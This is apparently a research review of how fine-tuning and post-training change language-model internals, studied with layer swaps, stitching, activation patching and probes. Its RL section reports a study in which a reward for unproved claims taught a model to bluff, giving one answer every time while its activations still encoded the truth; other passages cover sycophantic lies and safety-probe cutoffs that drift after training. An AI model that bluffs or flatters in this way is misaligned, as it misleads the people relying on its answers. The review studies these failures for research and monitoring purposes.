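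Li and colleagues measured the spread of the importance scores with normalised entropy, which is 0 if one layer has all the importance and 1 if every layer has an equal share. Their values ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. In a 16-layer network, 0.40 would correspond to an even spread over about 3 layers, and 0.74 to an even spread over about 8. The paper describes the result as "highly localised", which fits the low end of the range better than the high end.

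The paper calls the relationship between importance and change weak but gives no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to judge how weak the relationship is.

The mismatch is also less surprising because the scores measure how much a component contributes to the fine-tuned model's answers, including whatever it already did before fine-tuning. A middle layer that identifies sentiment equally well in both models would score highly without having changed. Finding out which *changes* matter requires swapping components between the two models.

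### Swapping layers between the two models

Zhao and colleagues did this with the publicly released models from their comparison of pretrained and instruction-trained versions. They chose OLMo2, in four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B because both have versions trained on example answers without later preference training.

The late layers again changed most. In OLMo2-32B, the average activation moved by less than 1 unit through most of the network and by more than 12 at the end. A refitted probe's bias would absorb this shift. When the researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model themselves, the change in the attention weights rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last.

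Zhao and colleagues then replaced blocks of layers in the pretrained OLMo2-13B with the corresponding layers from the fine-tuned model and tested it on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. Replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. They report the same pattern across other datasets and models, and conclude that the middle layers are more stable and integrate new knowledge without overwriting the old.

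The MMLU differences of one, two and three questions in a thousand are too small to support that conclusion on their own. Even on a test of 14,000 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about 0.004, although a paired comparison would be more precise. MMLU is also a poor test here because it mostly measures knowledge from pretraining. A swap would be more informative on a task where the two complete models perform very differently.

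Their experiments with selective training are stronger evidence. They divided the 7-billion-parameter model into fifths, and the gain in school maths described earlier came from training only one of them. They call this segment "upper-middle", but by their own labelling it is the second fifth from the bottom, at relative depths of 0.2 to 0.4. In the 32-billion-parameter model, training only the best segment, at depths of 0.2 to 0.6, gave a score of 32%, compared with 29% when all layers were trained.

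The researchers also divided OLMo2-13B more finely, into tenths, and trained each tenth alone. Accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic statements, varied smoothly from tenth to tenth. It was 45.0% for the first, peaked at 47.7% for the fifth, and fell to 38.2% for the last. The last layers, which change most when the whole network is trained, were therefore the worst ones to train alone.

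### Middle layers against late layers

Billa, Li and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues agree that ordinary fine-tuning changes late activations most. All three also have evidence that the amount of change is a poor guide to which layers matter or where training helps. In a side experiment, Billa added LoRA to the BERT layers that had changed most, and the final masked-word loss was 2.44, worse than the 2.31 for randomly chosen layers and the 2.26 for all layers. But in Mamba, where change is more concentrated, the same strategy beat random layers in five of six comparisons.

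Only Zhao and colleagues argue that the middle layers are responsible for the new behaviour, but they show most clearly that the middle is a good place to train. Li and colleagues find that importance is concentrated in some layers, without singling out the middle. Billa finds that the middle changes most only in particular cases, such as Pythia-160M with equal steps.

Another patching study points to the early layers instead. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, fine-tuned the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B on four datasets and ranked its layers by how much disabling their modules changed the model's prediction. Only the first three layers were among the top seven for every dataset. On average, the layers shared by two top-seven lists made up 39.5% of all the layers in either list, compared with about 18% for lists drawn at random (calculated here). But disabling a module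 removes everything it does, including what it learned in pretraining. The rankings also correlated with those from the model before fine-tuning, at 0.63 to 0.89 across five setups, so they probably reflect the original network as much as what LoRA changed.

The best layers to train also depend on what the model has to learn. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) restricted LoRA to an early, middle or late quarter of the layers in Llama-3.1-8B. They taught the model several kinds of invented material and tested whether it could apply what it had learned to new examples.

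| What the model learned | Early | Middle | Late | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 20.4% | – | 63.1% | 82.0% |
| Cause and effect | 55.1% | 68.0% | 58.7% | 80.2% |
| Procedures | 33.8% | 62.4% | – | 68.7% |

(The early and late figures for cause and effect are calculated from reported differences. The paper's main text gives no figures for the cells with a dash, but late was the best single region for facts and middle for procedures.)

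Training all layers worked best for all three, but it also involved four times as many LoRA weights. The main patterns largely held when the researchers matched the number of weights. They also repeated the experiment on four other models. In all five models, training late layers worked better than training early layers for facts, and training middle layers worked better than training early layers for procedures. Middle layers also did better than early layers for cause and effect in four of the five. What the model was learning accounted for 25% of the variation in these depth profiles, and the choice of model accounted for 34%.

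## Chat models that keep information and change their answers

Zhao and colleagues swapped layers between a pretrained language model and its instruction-tuned version, but the swaps hardly affected exam scores. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, made similar swaps but tested judgments that training had clearly changed, and compared the models' answers with the results of probes on the same models.

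The fine-tuning here is post-training, the series of stages that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Later stages include direct preference optimisation, in which it learns to prefer the better of two candidate answers, and reinforcement learning. The pretrained model, called the base model, is the frozen network in these comparisons.

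According to one influential view, a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it how to respond. If so, post-training should leave the model's representations mostly unchanged and alter the readout, the computation in later positions and layers that turns represented information into an answer.

Laubrock tested this on six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The main task was to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Each prompt contained the text, followed by the question. The model's score for a text was the log probability of answering "KI" (AI) minus that of answering "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the two options.

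### Sensitivity and threshold

A model can fail at this task because it can't tell the texts apart or because it leans towards one answer. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity, written d', measures how well the scores order the texts, and the criterion is the threshold at which the answer switches. Laubrock computed

d' = √2 · z(AUC),

where z converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve.

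Suppose three AI texts score −1, −2 and −5, and three human texts score −3, −4 and −6. Every score is below zero, so the model answers "human" each time and is right half the time. But the AI text has the higher score in 7 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78 and d' is 1.08. Adding 7 to every score would make the model answer "AI" each time without changing d'. If the two groups exchanged scores, the human text would have the higher score in most pairs, so the AUC would be 0.22 and d' would be −1.08. Changing the threshold could not produce this reversal, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

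A misplaced threshold explains some gaps between probes and answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small Qwen3 model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, although half were invalid. A probe reached an AUC of 0.96, but the margin by which the model favored "yes" over "no" already had an AUC of 0.89. Moving the threshold on that margin raised the accuracy of the model's answers from 50% to 81%.

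### Good probes and poor answers

Laubrock's models had a different problem. The table gives the d' of their answers before and after post-training, using the same plain prompt. The last row gives the median d' of probes on the prompt's last token, two thirds of the way up the network.

| | Chat messages | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
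| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |
| Probes | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |

Post-training lowered d' by an average of 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model that started at chance, a drop of that size would reduce the share of correctly ordered pairs from 50% to about 40%. The average drop was similar across three wordings of the prompt (0.29), but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type showed a drop with all three.

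These figures reflect graded preferences more than visible behaviour, because in 23 of the 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to over 95% of the texts. The information was also simple enough that a classifier using only word frequencies reached a d' of 1.73 on the chat messages, better than the median probe.

Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives in the chat messages as signs of AI writing. But in this collection, the students used more long words and adjectives, while the AI messages had more verbs and adverbs. Including 16 correctly labelled examples in the prompt usually helped, but in all five comparisons the post-trained model still did worse than its base model.

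OLMo 2 and Apertus have public checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from each stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, nearly all the change came with SFT. OLMo 2's d' fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during SFT and was −0.44 at the end of post-training. Apertus's d' fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during SFT and stayed there.

### Base-trained probes on post-trained models

Laubrock also trained probes on each base model and tested them on its post-trained version, and vice versa. This was a slightly easier test than applying a transferred probe unchanged, because Laubrock first standardised each model's activations with that model's own means and variances. The loss is the drop in d' compared with a probe trained on the tested model itself.

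| Position | Depth | Average loss in d' |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the text, averaged | Every layer | At most 0.15 |
| Last token of the prompt | Upper third | 0.7 to 1.9 |

For a probe whose d' would otherwise be 2, a drop in d' of 0.15 multiplies the error (1 − AUC) by about 1.2, a drop of 0.7 multiplies it by about 2.3, and a drop of 1.9 multiplies it by about 6. All conversions to error in this section were calculated for this report.

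The result for the text tokens depends mostly on the chat messages. On the textbook summaries, 89% of the probes at those positions were at the maximum measurable d', so they couldn't detect a moderate loss. On the chat messages, where such a loss could be measured, d' fell by at most 0.16 in any model.

At the last token, some information became harder to decode even with refitted probes, so post-training did more than redirect an intact signal there. In the upper third of Gemma 3 4B's layers, the refitted probes' d' fell by 0.90 on the textbook summaries, and it fell by 0.38 to 0.70 on at least one set of texts in three other model families.

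### Model stitching

Probes can't show which of these changes affected the answers. To find out, Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another.

1. Run the prompt through the first k layers of checkpoint A.
2. Pass the resulting activations, at every token position, to layer k + 1 of checkpoint B.
3. Run the rest of checkpoint B and record its score for the text.
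4. Repeat for all the texts, compute d', and try other values of k and the opposite arrangement.

The halves fit together because both checkpoints come from the same pretrained weights. The table gives the d' of the 32-layer models' answers on the textbook summaries.

| Lower layers | Upper layers | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base | SFT | 0.59 (first 8) | −0.01 (first 16) |
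| SFT | Base | −0.50 (first 8) | −0.48 (first 6) |

In each case, the hybrid's answers resembled those of the checkpoint that supplied its lower layers. If post-training had changed only the final steps of producing an answer, the hybrid's answers would have depended on which checkpoint supplied its upper layers.

However, some hybrids scored outside the range of their two parents. Apertus with 8 SFT layers at the bottom did much worse than either parent, while with only one SFT layer there it scored 0.73, better than both. Stitching didn't disrupt judgments about plain facts in this way, but those were already well above chance. On the chat messages, early base layers largely removed the effect of SFT, but 8 early SFT layers were not enough to produce it.

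### Activation patching between checkpoints

Stitching replaces everything below a certain layer. Activation patching can replace the activations at selected tokens only, which shows where in the prompt the models differ at that layer.

1. Run the prompt through the donor checkpoint and save its activations after layer k.
2. Run the same prompt through the recipient checkpoint up to layer k.
3. Overwrite the recipient's activations at the chosen tokens with the donor's.
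4. Let the recipient finish, and see how far its d' moves towards the donor's.

At layer 16, replacing the activations for the text itself made almost no difference. The Apertus base model stayed at 0.43 with the SFT model's activations for the text, but fell to −0.42 with the SFT model's activations for the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the answer cue. In the other direction, the base model's activations for those later tokens raised the SFT model from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2 behaved the same way.

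Laubrock then repeated the test at 12 depths. From about layer 14 onwards, the tokens after the text carried the difference in both models. Text activations had no effect at any layer of OLMo 2, but in Apertus they carried roughly a quarter to a half of the difference in much of the lower network. The instruction before the text, which already mentioned humans and AI, also carried part of the difference in both models.

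### How early weights can change later positions

The stitching and patching results are compatible, even though stitching points to early layers and patching points to late positions in the prompt. A layer applies the same weights at every position, so changing an early layer can change how information from the text reaches the question and answer cue. By the middle of the network, the result is stored at those later positions.

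As a made-up example of how this could work, suppose the text tokens carry a value t that is +1 for AI texts and −1 for human texts, but has the wrong sign for 10% of the texts. The base model's early layers copy t to the answer cue. SFT changes these layers to copy −t instead. The upper layers are identical in both models and answer "AI" if the value at the cue is positive.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
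| Answer error, base → SFT | 10% → 90% |
| SFT early layers under base upper layers | Answers reverse |
| Patching the text tokens at mid-depth | No effect |
| Patching the answer cue at mid-depth | Answers reverse |
| Refitted probe at either position | 10% error in both models, R = 1 |
| Base-trained probe at the answer cue | 90% error after SFT |

The Apertus results require only a small addition. If SFT also altered the text activations in the lower layers, later tokens could have taken in that change before layer 14, and replacing the text activations after that would be too late. Patching therefore locates a difference at a given depth but doesn't identify the computation that created it. Stitching at a layer is the same as patching every position there, so the two methods don't provide independent evidence.

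In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) used a similar exchange to test whether changes in late layers work on their own. Zhou took five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found the first word on which each pair disagreed. Replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned ones raised the preference for the tuned model's word by 0.76 logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) when the lower layers came from the base model, and by 2.44 when they came from the tuned model. Much of the late layers' effect therefore depended on changes below them. In contrast, the late layers of a model fine-tuned for mathematics had about the same effect on maths prompts with either set of lower layers, adding 3.43 logits with the base model's and 3.28 with its own.

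### Negated statements

The authorship texts can't be shared, so Laubrock repeated the analysis with a public set of 748 pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Post-training mostly improved the answers on these statements. The maximum measurable d' was 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
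| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

(The Gemma base models gave only about a quarter of their probability or less to "True" and "False" combined, so their answers are less reliable.)

The Apertus base model ordered about 73% of pairs wrongly, although a probe on its last token made no errors. A probe trained on simple statements ranked negated ones backwards in both Apertus and OLMo 2, which may explain these errors. The probe would do this if it detected whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

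The probes made almost no errors before or after post-training, so an error ratio is uninformative here, but patching showed that the representation of the statement did change. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's activations from the SFT model into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could already use the new version. The figure was still 75% when the statement came before the question, so the transfer didn't depend on the model knowing the question while reading the statement. In Apertus and the two Gemma models, the highest transfer from the statement's activations ranged from 19% to 45%. From about the middle layers onward in all four networks, the improvement was in the activations of the tokens after the statement.

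Judgments of miscellaneous facts changed much less. The OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d' of 1.79, compared with 2.15 for the probe, so a better readout had little more decodable information to use.

### Training with 2,000 labelled examples

The SFT data may explain why one judgment got worse and the other better. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used for OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text.

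To test the effect of such examples directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of these conversations, both with and without 1,994 authorship judgments of German news articles. The table gives the d' of the answers, averaged over three training runs.

| Test texts | No judgments added | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out news | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
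| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on three sets of texts but reversed them on the chat messages. Adding the same articles with an unrelated yes-or-no question had little effect on the three original sets, so practice at judging texts doesn't explain the result.

The reversal probably happened because signs of AI writing in news are misleading in chats. A probe trained on the base model's representations of news also ranked the chat messages backwards, with a d' of −0.44. Its scores for individual messages correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels. Classifiers based on words or letter sequences in the news matched the answers of the correctly trained models less closely, which suggests that training connected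 those answers to a signal the base model already represented.

Probes transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss at the text tokens. At the last token, where the model gives its answer, the loss on newspaper segments was 2.09 after training with correct labels and 0.86 after training with random ones. Training with random labels therefore reorganised the representations at that token without improving the answers.

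The experiment shows that a small amount of data can determine how a model uses a feature. It doesn't show that the official post-training harmed authorship judgments in the same way, because the 20,000 ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce that decline.

### Reporting the token position

A chat model's behaviour can change greatly even when the probe error ratio at the text tokens is near 1. In the training experiment, the model's answers misordered about 52% of newspaper pairs without added judgments and 6% with correct labels, while the text-token probes hardly changed. A study should therefore report the token position along with the layer.

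Averaging over the whole prompt can hide the positions that matter. In a prompt with 200 tokens of text and 25 tokens of question and answer cue, the question and cue contribute only a ninth of the average. Results from the last token alone are also hard to interpret, because a change there could come from the text's representation, the question or the output format. The most informative comparison gives separate curves for the text, the question and the last token, with both refitted and transferred probes.

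The wording of the prompt also affects which direction a probe finds. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on prompts that asked whether the statement was correct. In the early and middle layers, the two kinds of probe found directions that had little in common, and for simple facts the directions were almost at right angles. If a base model gets a plain prompt and its chat version gets a chat template, a difference between their probes may come from the prompts.

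Particular tokens also seem to matter for other fine-tuned behaviours. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) copied the key-value cache, the stored information through which later tokens attend to earlier ones, from models fine-tuned with LoRA into the original chat models. This usually transferred habits such as always replying in German, but not skills such as extracting data into a fixed format. The biggest jumps in transfer came at a few tokens in the system prompt and chat template, which were the same in every training example. Laubrock's prompts had no template, so the important positions in them may be wherever the prompt sets the task. Loos and Eberle's models seemed to depend less on the cache when trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning.

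### Truth and refusal in other chat models

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained models on two kinds of directions: those that separate true from false statements, and those that separate requests a model should refuse from requests it shouldn't. The truth directions were very similar in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe from the base model classified statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy in the chat version, compared with 94.7% for the chat model's own probe.

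The error ratio can differ from 1 even when the direction is stable. On the same city statements, the base model's own probe was 81.1% accurate, so the refitted ratio was 0.28. For statements about Spanish translations, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 95.2%, a ratio of 1.70. Du and colleagues took activations from the last token and trained each probe on five other topics, so these ratios partly reflect how well a probe generalises between topics.

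The refusal direction changed much more. The chat model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a similar difference in OLMo-3, where the refusal directions before and after post-training had a cosine similarity of 0.155. That is about twice the maximum expected for unrelated directions, based on the study's control, so the base model had at most a weak precursor of the later refusal direction.

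Reblitz-Richardson also found that SFT rotated the directions representing moral content by about 40 degrees, while a probe for that content stayed at 100% accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson describes this as a reorientation of existing moral understanding. The rotation is clear, but a probe that stays at 100% can't show whether the feature became stronger or weaker.

Post-training can also change how features relate to one another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. The AUC was 0.74 for the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 for the chat versions. Probes trained on the lies themselves still worked well in the larger chat model, so the information remained but had become less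 aligned with ordinary truth. Part of the difference could come from the test items, because the lies were the models' own answers and probably differed between the base and chat versions.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured the effects of individual attention heads, the units within an attention module, in Llama-3.1-8B. Post-training hardly affected the heads that retrieve the correct answer, but it raised the average effect of the ten strongest early heads that carry a stated opinion from 0.051 to 0.116. A wrong opinion in the prompt therefore had more influence on the model, even though it could still retrieve the right answer.

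## Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to bluff

Official post-training changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which change made Laubrock's chat models misjudge texts. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) deliberately produced a similar failure. Using reinforcement learning (RL), they turned a model that was almost always right on a logic task into one that gave the same answer every time, then used probes to check whether it still represented the correct answer.

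### A reward for bluffing

Each problem consists of facts, rules and a goal. Suppose the facts are p1 and p2, one rule derives p3 from p1 and p2, and another derives the goal, p4, from p3. The goal is then derivable. If the second rule required p6 instead of p3, and p6 was neither a fact nor derivable, the goal would be underivable. The model, a Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned on such problems, must answer "derivable" with a proof or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. A program checks the proof or the list.

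The reward was 1 for a valid proof, 0.6 for answering "derivable" without one, an amount r for answering "underivable" with a valid list, and 0 for an invalid list. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unproved claims to imitate tasks such as checking code, where tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right.

An underivable goal has no valid proof, so answering "derivable" is a bluff that always earns 0.6. The honest answer earns r only if the list is valid. Before RL, the list was valid 77% of the time, so with r at 0.621 the honest answer earned an average of 0.48, less than the bluff. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples eight answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so bluffs became more common. In one run with this reward, the share of underivable goals that the model identified fell from 99% to 85% after 20 steps, 1%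 after 40 and zero after 60.

Just below the break-even point, some runs recovered, apparently because the model produced valid lists more often with practice. To test this, the researchers stopped checking the lists and instead rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's original success rate. Below break-even, all nine runs with random rewards collapsed, while five of the nine matched runs with real checking did not.

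### Two probes and two error ratios

Bottman and Oblomkov trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt. They used 560 problems for training and 240 for testing, with equal numbers of derivable and underivable goals overall. They refitted one probe at every checkpoint. They trained another before RL and transferred it unchanged, so a score above zero still meant "derivable". Before RL, this second probe was 99% accurate at layer 27, its best layer. For a second model, trained on problems with proofs three levels deep instead of two, the pre-RL probe was 90% accurate at layer 29.

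In ten of the runs on two-level problems, the final model identified at most 1% of underivable goals. In these collapsed models, the transferred probe's mean score was +22 to +27 for derivable goals and +2 to +13 for underivable ones. Between 55% and 98% of underivable goals now scored above zero, so the probe classified them as derivable.

It still ranked the goals well. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, was 0.92 to 0.99 in the ten models.

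The table gives the collapsed models' average errors, each followed in brackets by its ratio to the error before RL. The averages and ratios were calculated for this report from the published accuracies.

| Proof depth | Collapsed runs | Error before RL | Refitted probe | Transferred probe, old cutoff | Transferred probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 1% | 2.2% (2.2) | 40.7% (41) | 0.92–0.99 |
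| 3 | 6 | 9.6% | 10.6% (1.1) | 44.9% (4.7) | 0.90–0.95 |

The two ratios differ so much because refitting can change the probe's direction and cutoff, while the transferred probe keeps the original ones. At depth 2, the transferred probe made about 18 times as many mistakes as the refitted one on the same activations.

The depth-2 ratios are approximate because an accuracy of 99% on 240 problems means two or three mistakes. The refitted ratio could be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.7, and the transferred ratio from 33 to 49. The refitted probe's error rose by only about three mistakes, and this rise doesn't seem specific to collapse, because refitted probes made four to six mistakes on four models that had dipped and then recovered. The transferred ratio is much smaller at depth 3, mainly because the probe started with about ten times the error, while the final errors are similar at the two depths.

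### How much of the error comes from the cutoff

The AUROC allows a rough estimate of how well the old probe would do if it kept its direction but had a new cutoff. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width, the lowest possible error is

Φ(−z(AUROC) / √2),

where z is the same function as in the formula for d' and Φ is its inverse. The table applies this to the depth-2 run with the lowest AUROC and to one of the two with the highest.

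| Probe | AUROC 0.916 | AUROC 0.987 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | about 1% | about 1% |
| Old direction, old cutoff | 49.2% | 27.5% |
| Old direction, best cutoff (estimated) | 16.5% | 5.8% |
| New direction, new cutoff | 2.5% | 2.1% |

By this estimate, the outdated cutoff accounts for about two thirds of the increase in error in the first run and four fifths in the second. Most of the rest comes from the old direction, which was still informative but no longer the best available. Two layers earlier, at layer 25, the old direction was still nearly perfect in all ten models (AUROC 0.99 to 1.00).

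Correcting the cutoff requires some labelled problems from the trained model, but not a new probe. A cutoff of +17, for example, would lie between the two groups' mean scores in all ten models.

### What the old probe detects

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that a collapsed model still represents the truth but no longer reports it. However, the model was nearly always right before RL, so the probe could have learned to detect the model's upcoming answer rather than the truth. The results rule out the simplest version of this explanation. One collapsed model identified only 1% of underivable goals, while the old probe, even with its old cutoff, identified 45% of them from the same model's activations.

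The probe may still detect how strongly the model leans towards "derivable". The model could lean that way on every problem, but more strongly when the goal really is derivable. The margin between the probabilities of the two answers would then rank the goals too, as it did for the small Qwen3 model that answered "yes" to every question. Bottman and Oblomkov don't report that margin, so it isn't clear that the activations reveal more than the output probabilities would. They also didn't test whether changing the activations along the probe's direction changes the answer, so their result shows that derivability can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model relies on that information to answer.

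### A moved threshold, a rotated direction or lost information

When a probe performs worse after transfer, the best threshold may have moved, the feature's direction may have rotated, or the layer may have lost the information. Three measurements help tell these apart. The table shows what to expect when only one change has occurred.

| What changed | Old probe, old cutoff: error | Old probe: AUROC | Refitted probe: error |
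|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold moved | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Direction rotated | Usually rises | Usually falls | Unchanged |
| Information lost | Rises | Falls | Rises |

A refitted linear probe's error can also rise when the network still encodes the information in a nonlinear form, so claiming that the information is lost requires a test with a more flexible probe.

The threshold can move without reinforcement learning. Tsatsos tested probes for unsafe prompts on harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. With the default cutoff, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts in the base models. In versions trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces, the same probes and cutoff flagged 38% to 68%. The AUROC on the same benchmark changed by only −0.015 to +0.042, so anyone monitoring only AUROC would have missed the extra false alarms.

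A cutoff chosen on one dataset can also work poorly on another, even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set a cutoff that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another.

A change in a probe's direction is harder to interpret. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by GRPO on school maths. Probes fitted separately to each model distinguished maths problems from factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00. But the cosine similarity between the two models' probe directions averaged 0.445 across the layers and fell to 0.17 around the middle of the network. Nabi concludes that the information persisted while its direction changed.

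This doesn't show that the old probes would have failed, because Nabi didn't apply them to the new model. Word frequencies alone reached an AUROC of 0.99, and when a distinction is this easy, many directions can separate the groups. Even within the original model, the probe's direction and the line between the two group averages had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.85, although both reached an AUROC of 1.00 at their best layers.

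Nabi also had no control directions to show how much an unrelated feature's direction would have rotated. Tsatsos included such controls and found that, after training on reasoning traces, the direction for unsafe prompts rotated about as much as directions for arbitrary groupings of the prompts, and less than the direction for prompt length. The rotation therefore wasn't specific to safety.

RL doesn't always change a model's activations much. In a preliminary experiment with models trained by RL alone, Tsatsos found that their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the old probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Comparing directions measures how much they have rotated, but the old probe's AUROC on the new model shows whether that rotation affects the probe.

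### Following a fixed set of features

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for changes without choosing in advance which features to probe. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations pooled from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its checkpoints during RL on maths problems. They then fixed its dictionary of 12,288 features and used it to describe every checkpoint, so each feature referred to the same direction throughout.

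Training strengthened features for paragraph breaks, new reasoning steps, the symbols that mark off formulas, and arithmetic operators. It weakened features for the people, objects and units in the problems. The largest change in any feature's mean activation rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27 of 28.

The reward probably explains much of this pattern, because it required the answer to be both correct and inside a particular wrapper. Adding the amplified directions to the original model raised the share of answers that met both conditions from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the RL-trained model. Accuracy regardless of format rose from 27.5% to 33.3%, which is within the margin of error. Longer training did seem to improve the maths itself, as accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 more steps.

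### What a fixed dictionary can miss

The dictionary failed to reconstruct 52% of the variance in the activations before RL and 54% afterwards. A change in the unreconstructed half would not appear in its features. Pooling the checkpoints lets the dictionary learn features that emerge during training, but it could still miss a rare or weak one. Du and colleagues describe a synthetic benchmark for testing whether RL creates new features, but they report no results from it.

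A feature that has rotated can also look suppressed. If it turns 60 degrees away from its fixed direction, its projection onto that direction is half as large, although a refitted probe might decode it as well as before. The autoencoder allows only 32 features to be active at once, so a feature can also disappear from the description because others have become stronger.

Averaging a feature's activation over all goals can also hide a change in what the feature distinguishes. Suppose its activation is 1 for derivable goals and 0 for underivable ones, and training changes it to 0.5 for both. Its mean is still 0.5, but it no longer distinguishes the two. The mean can also change while the feature still distinguishes them. In the collapsed logic models, a feature aligned with the old probe would have looked amplified because the scores of underivable goals rose, but the mean alone would not have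 shown that those goals still scored lower than the derivable ones.

Du and colleagues could also have missed changes that arise only while the model is working through a problem. They measured the changes in mean activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its solution, but interpreted the features from the generated text that activated them.
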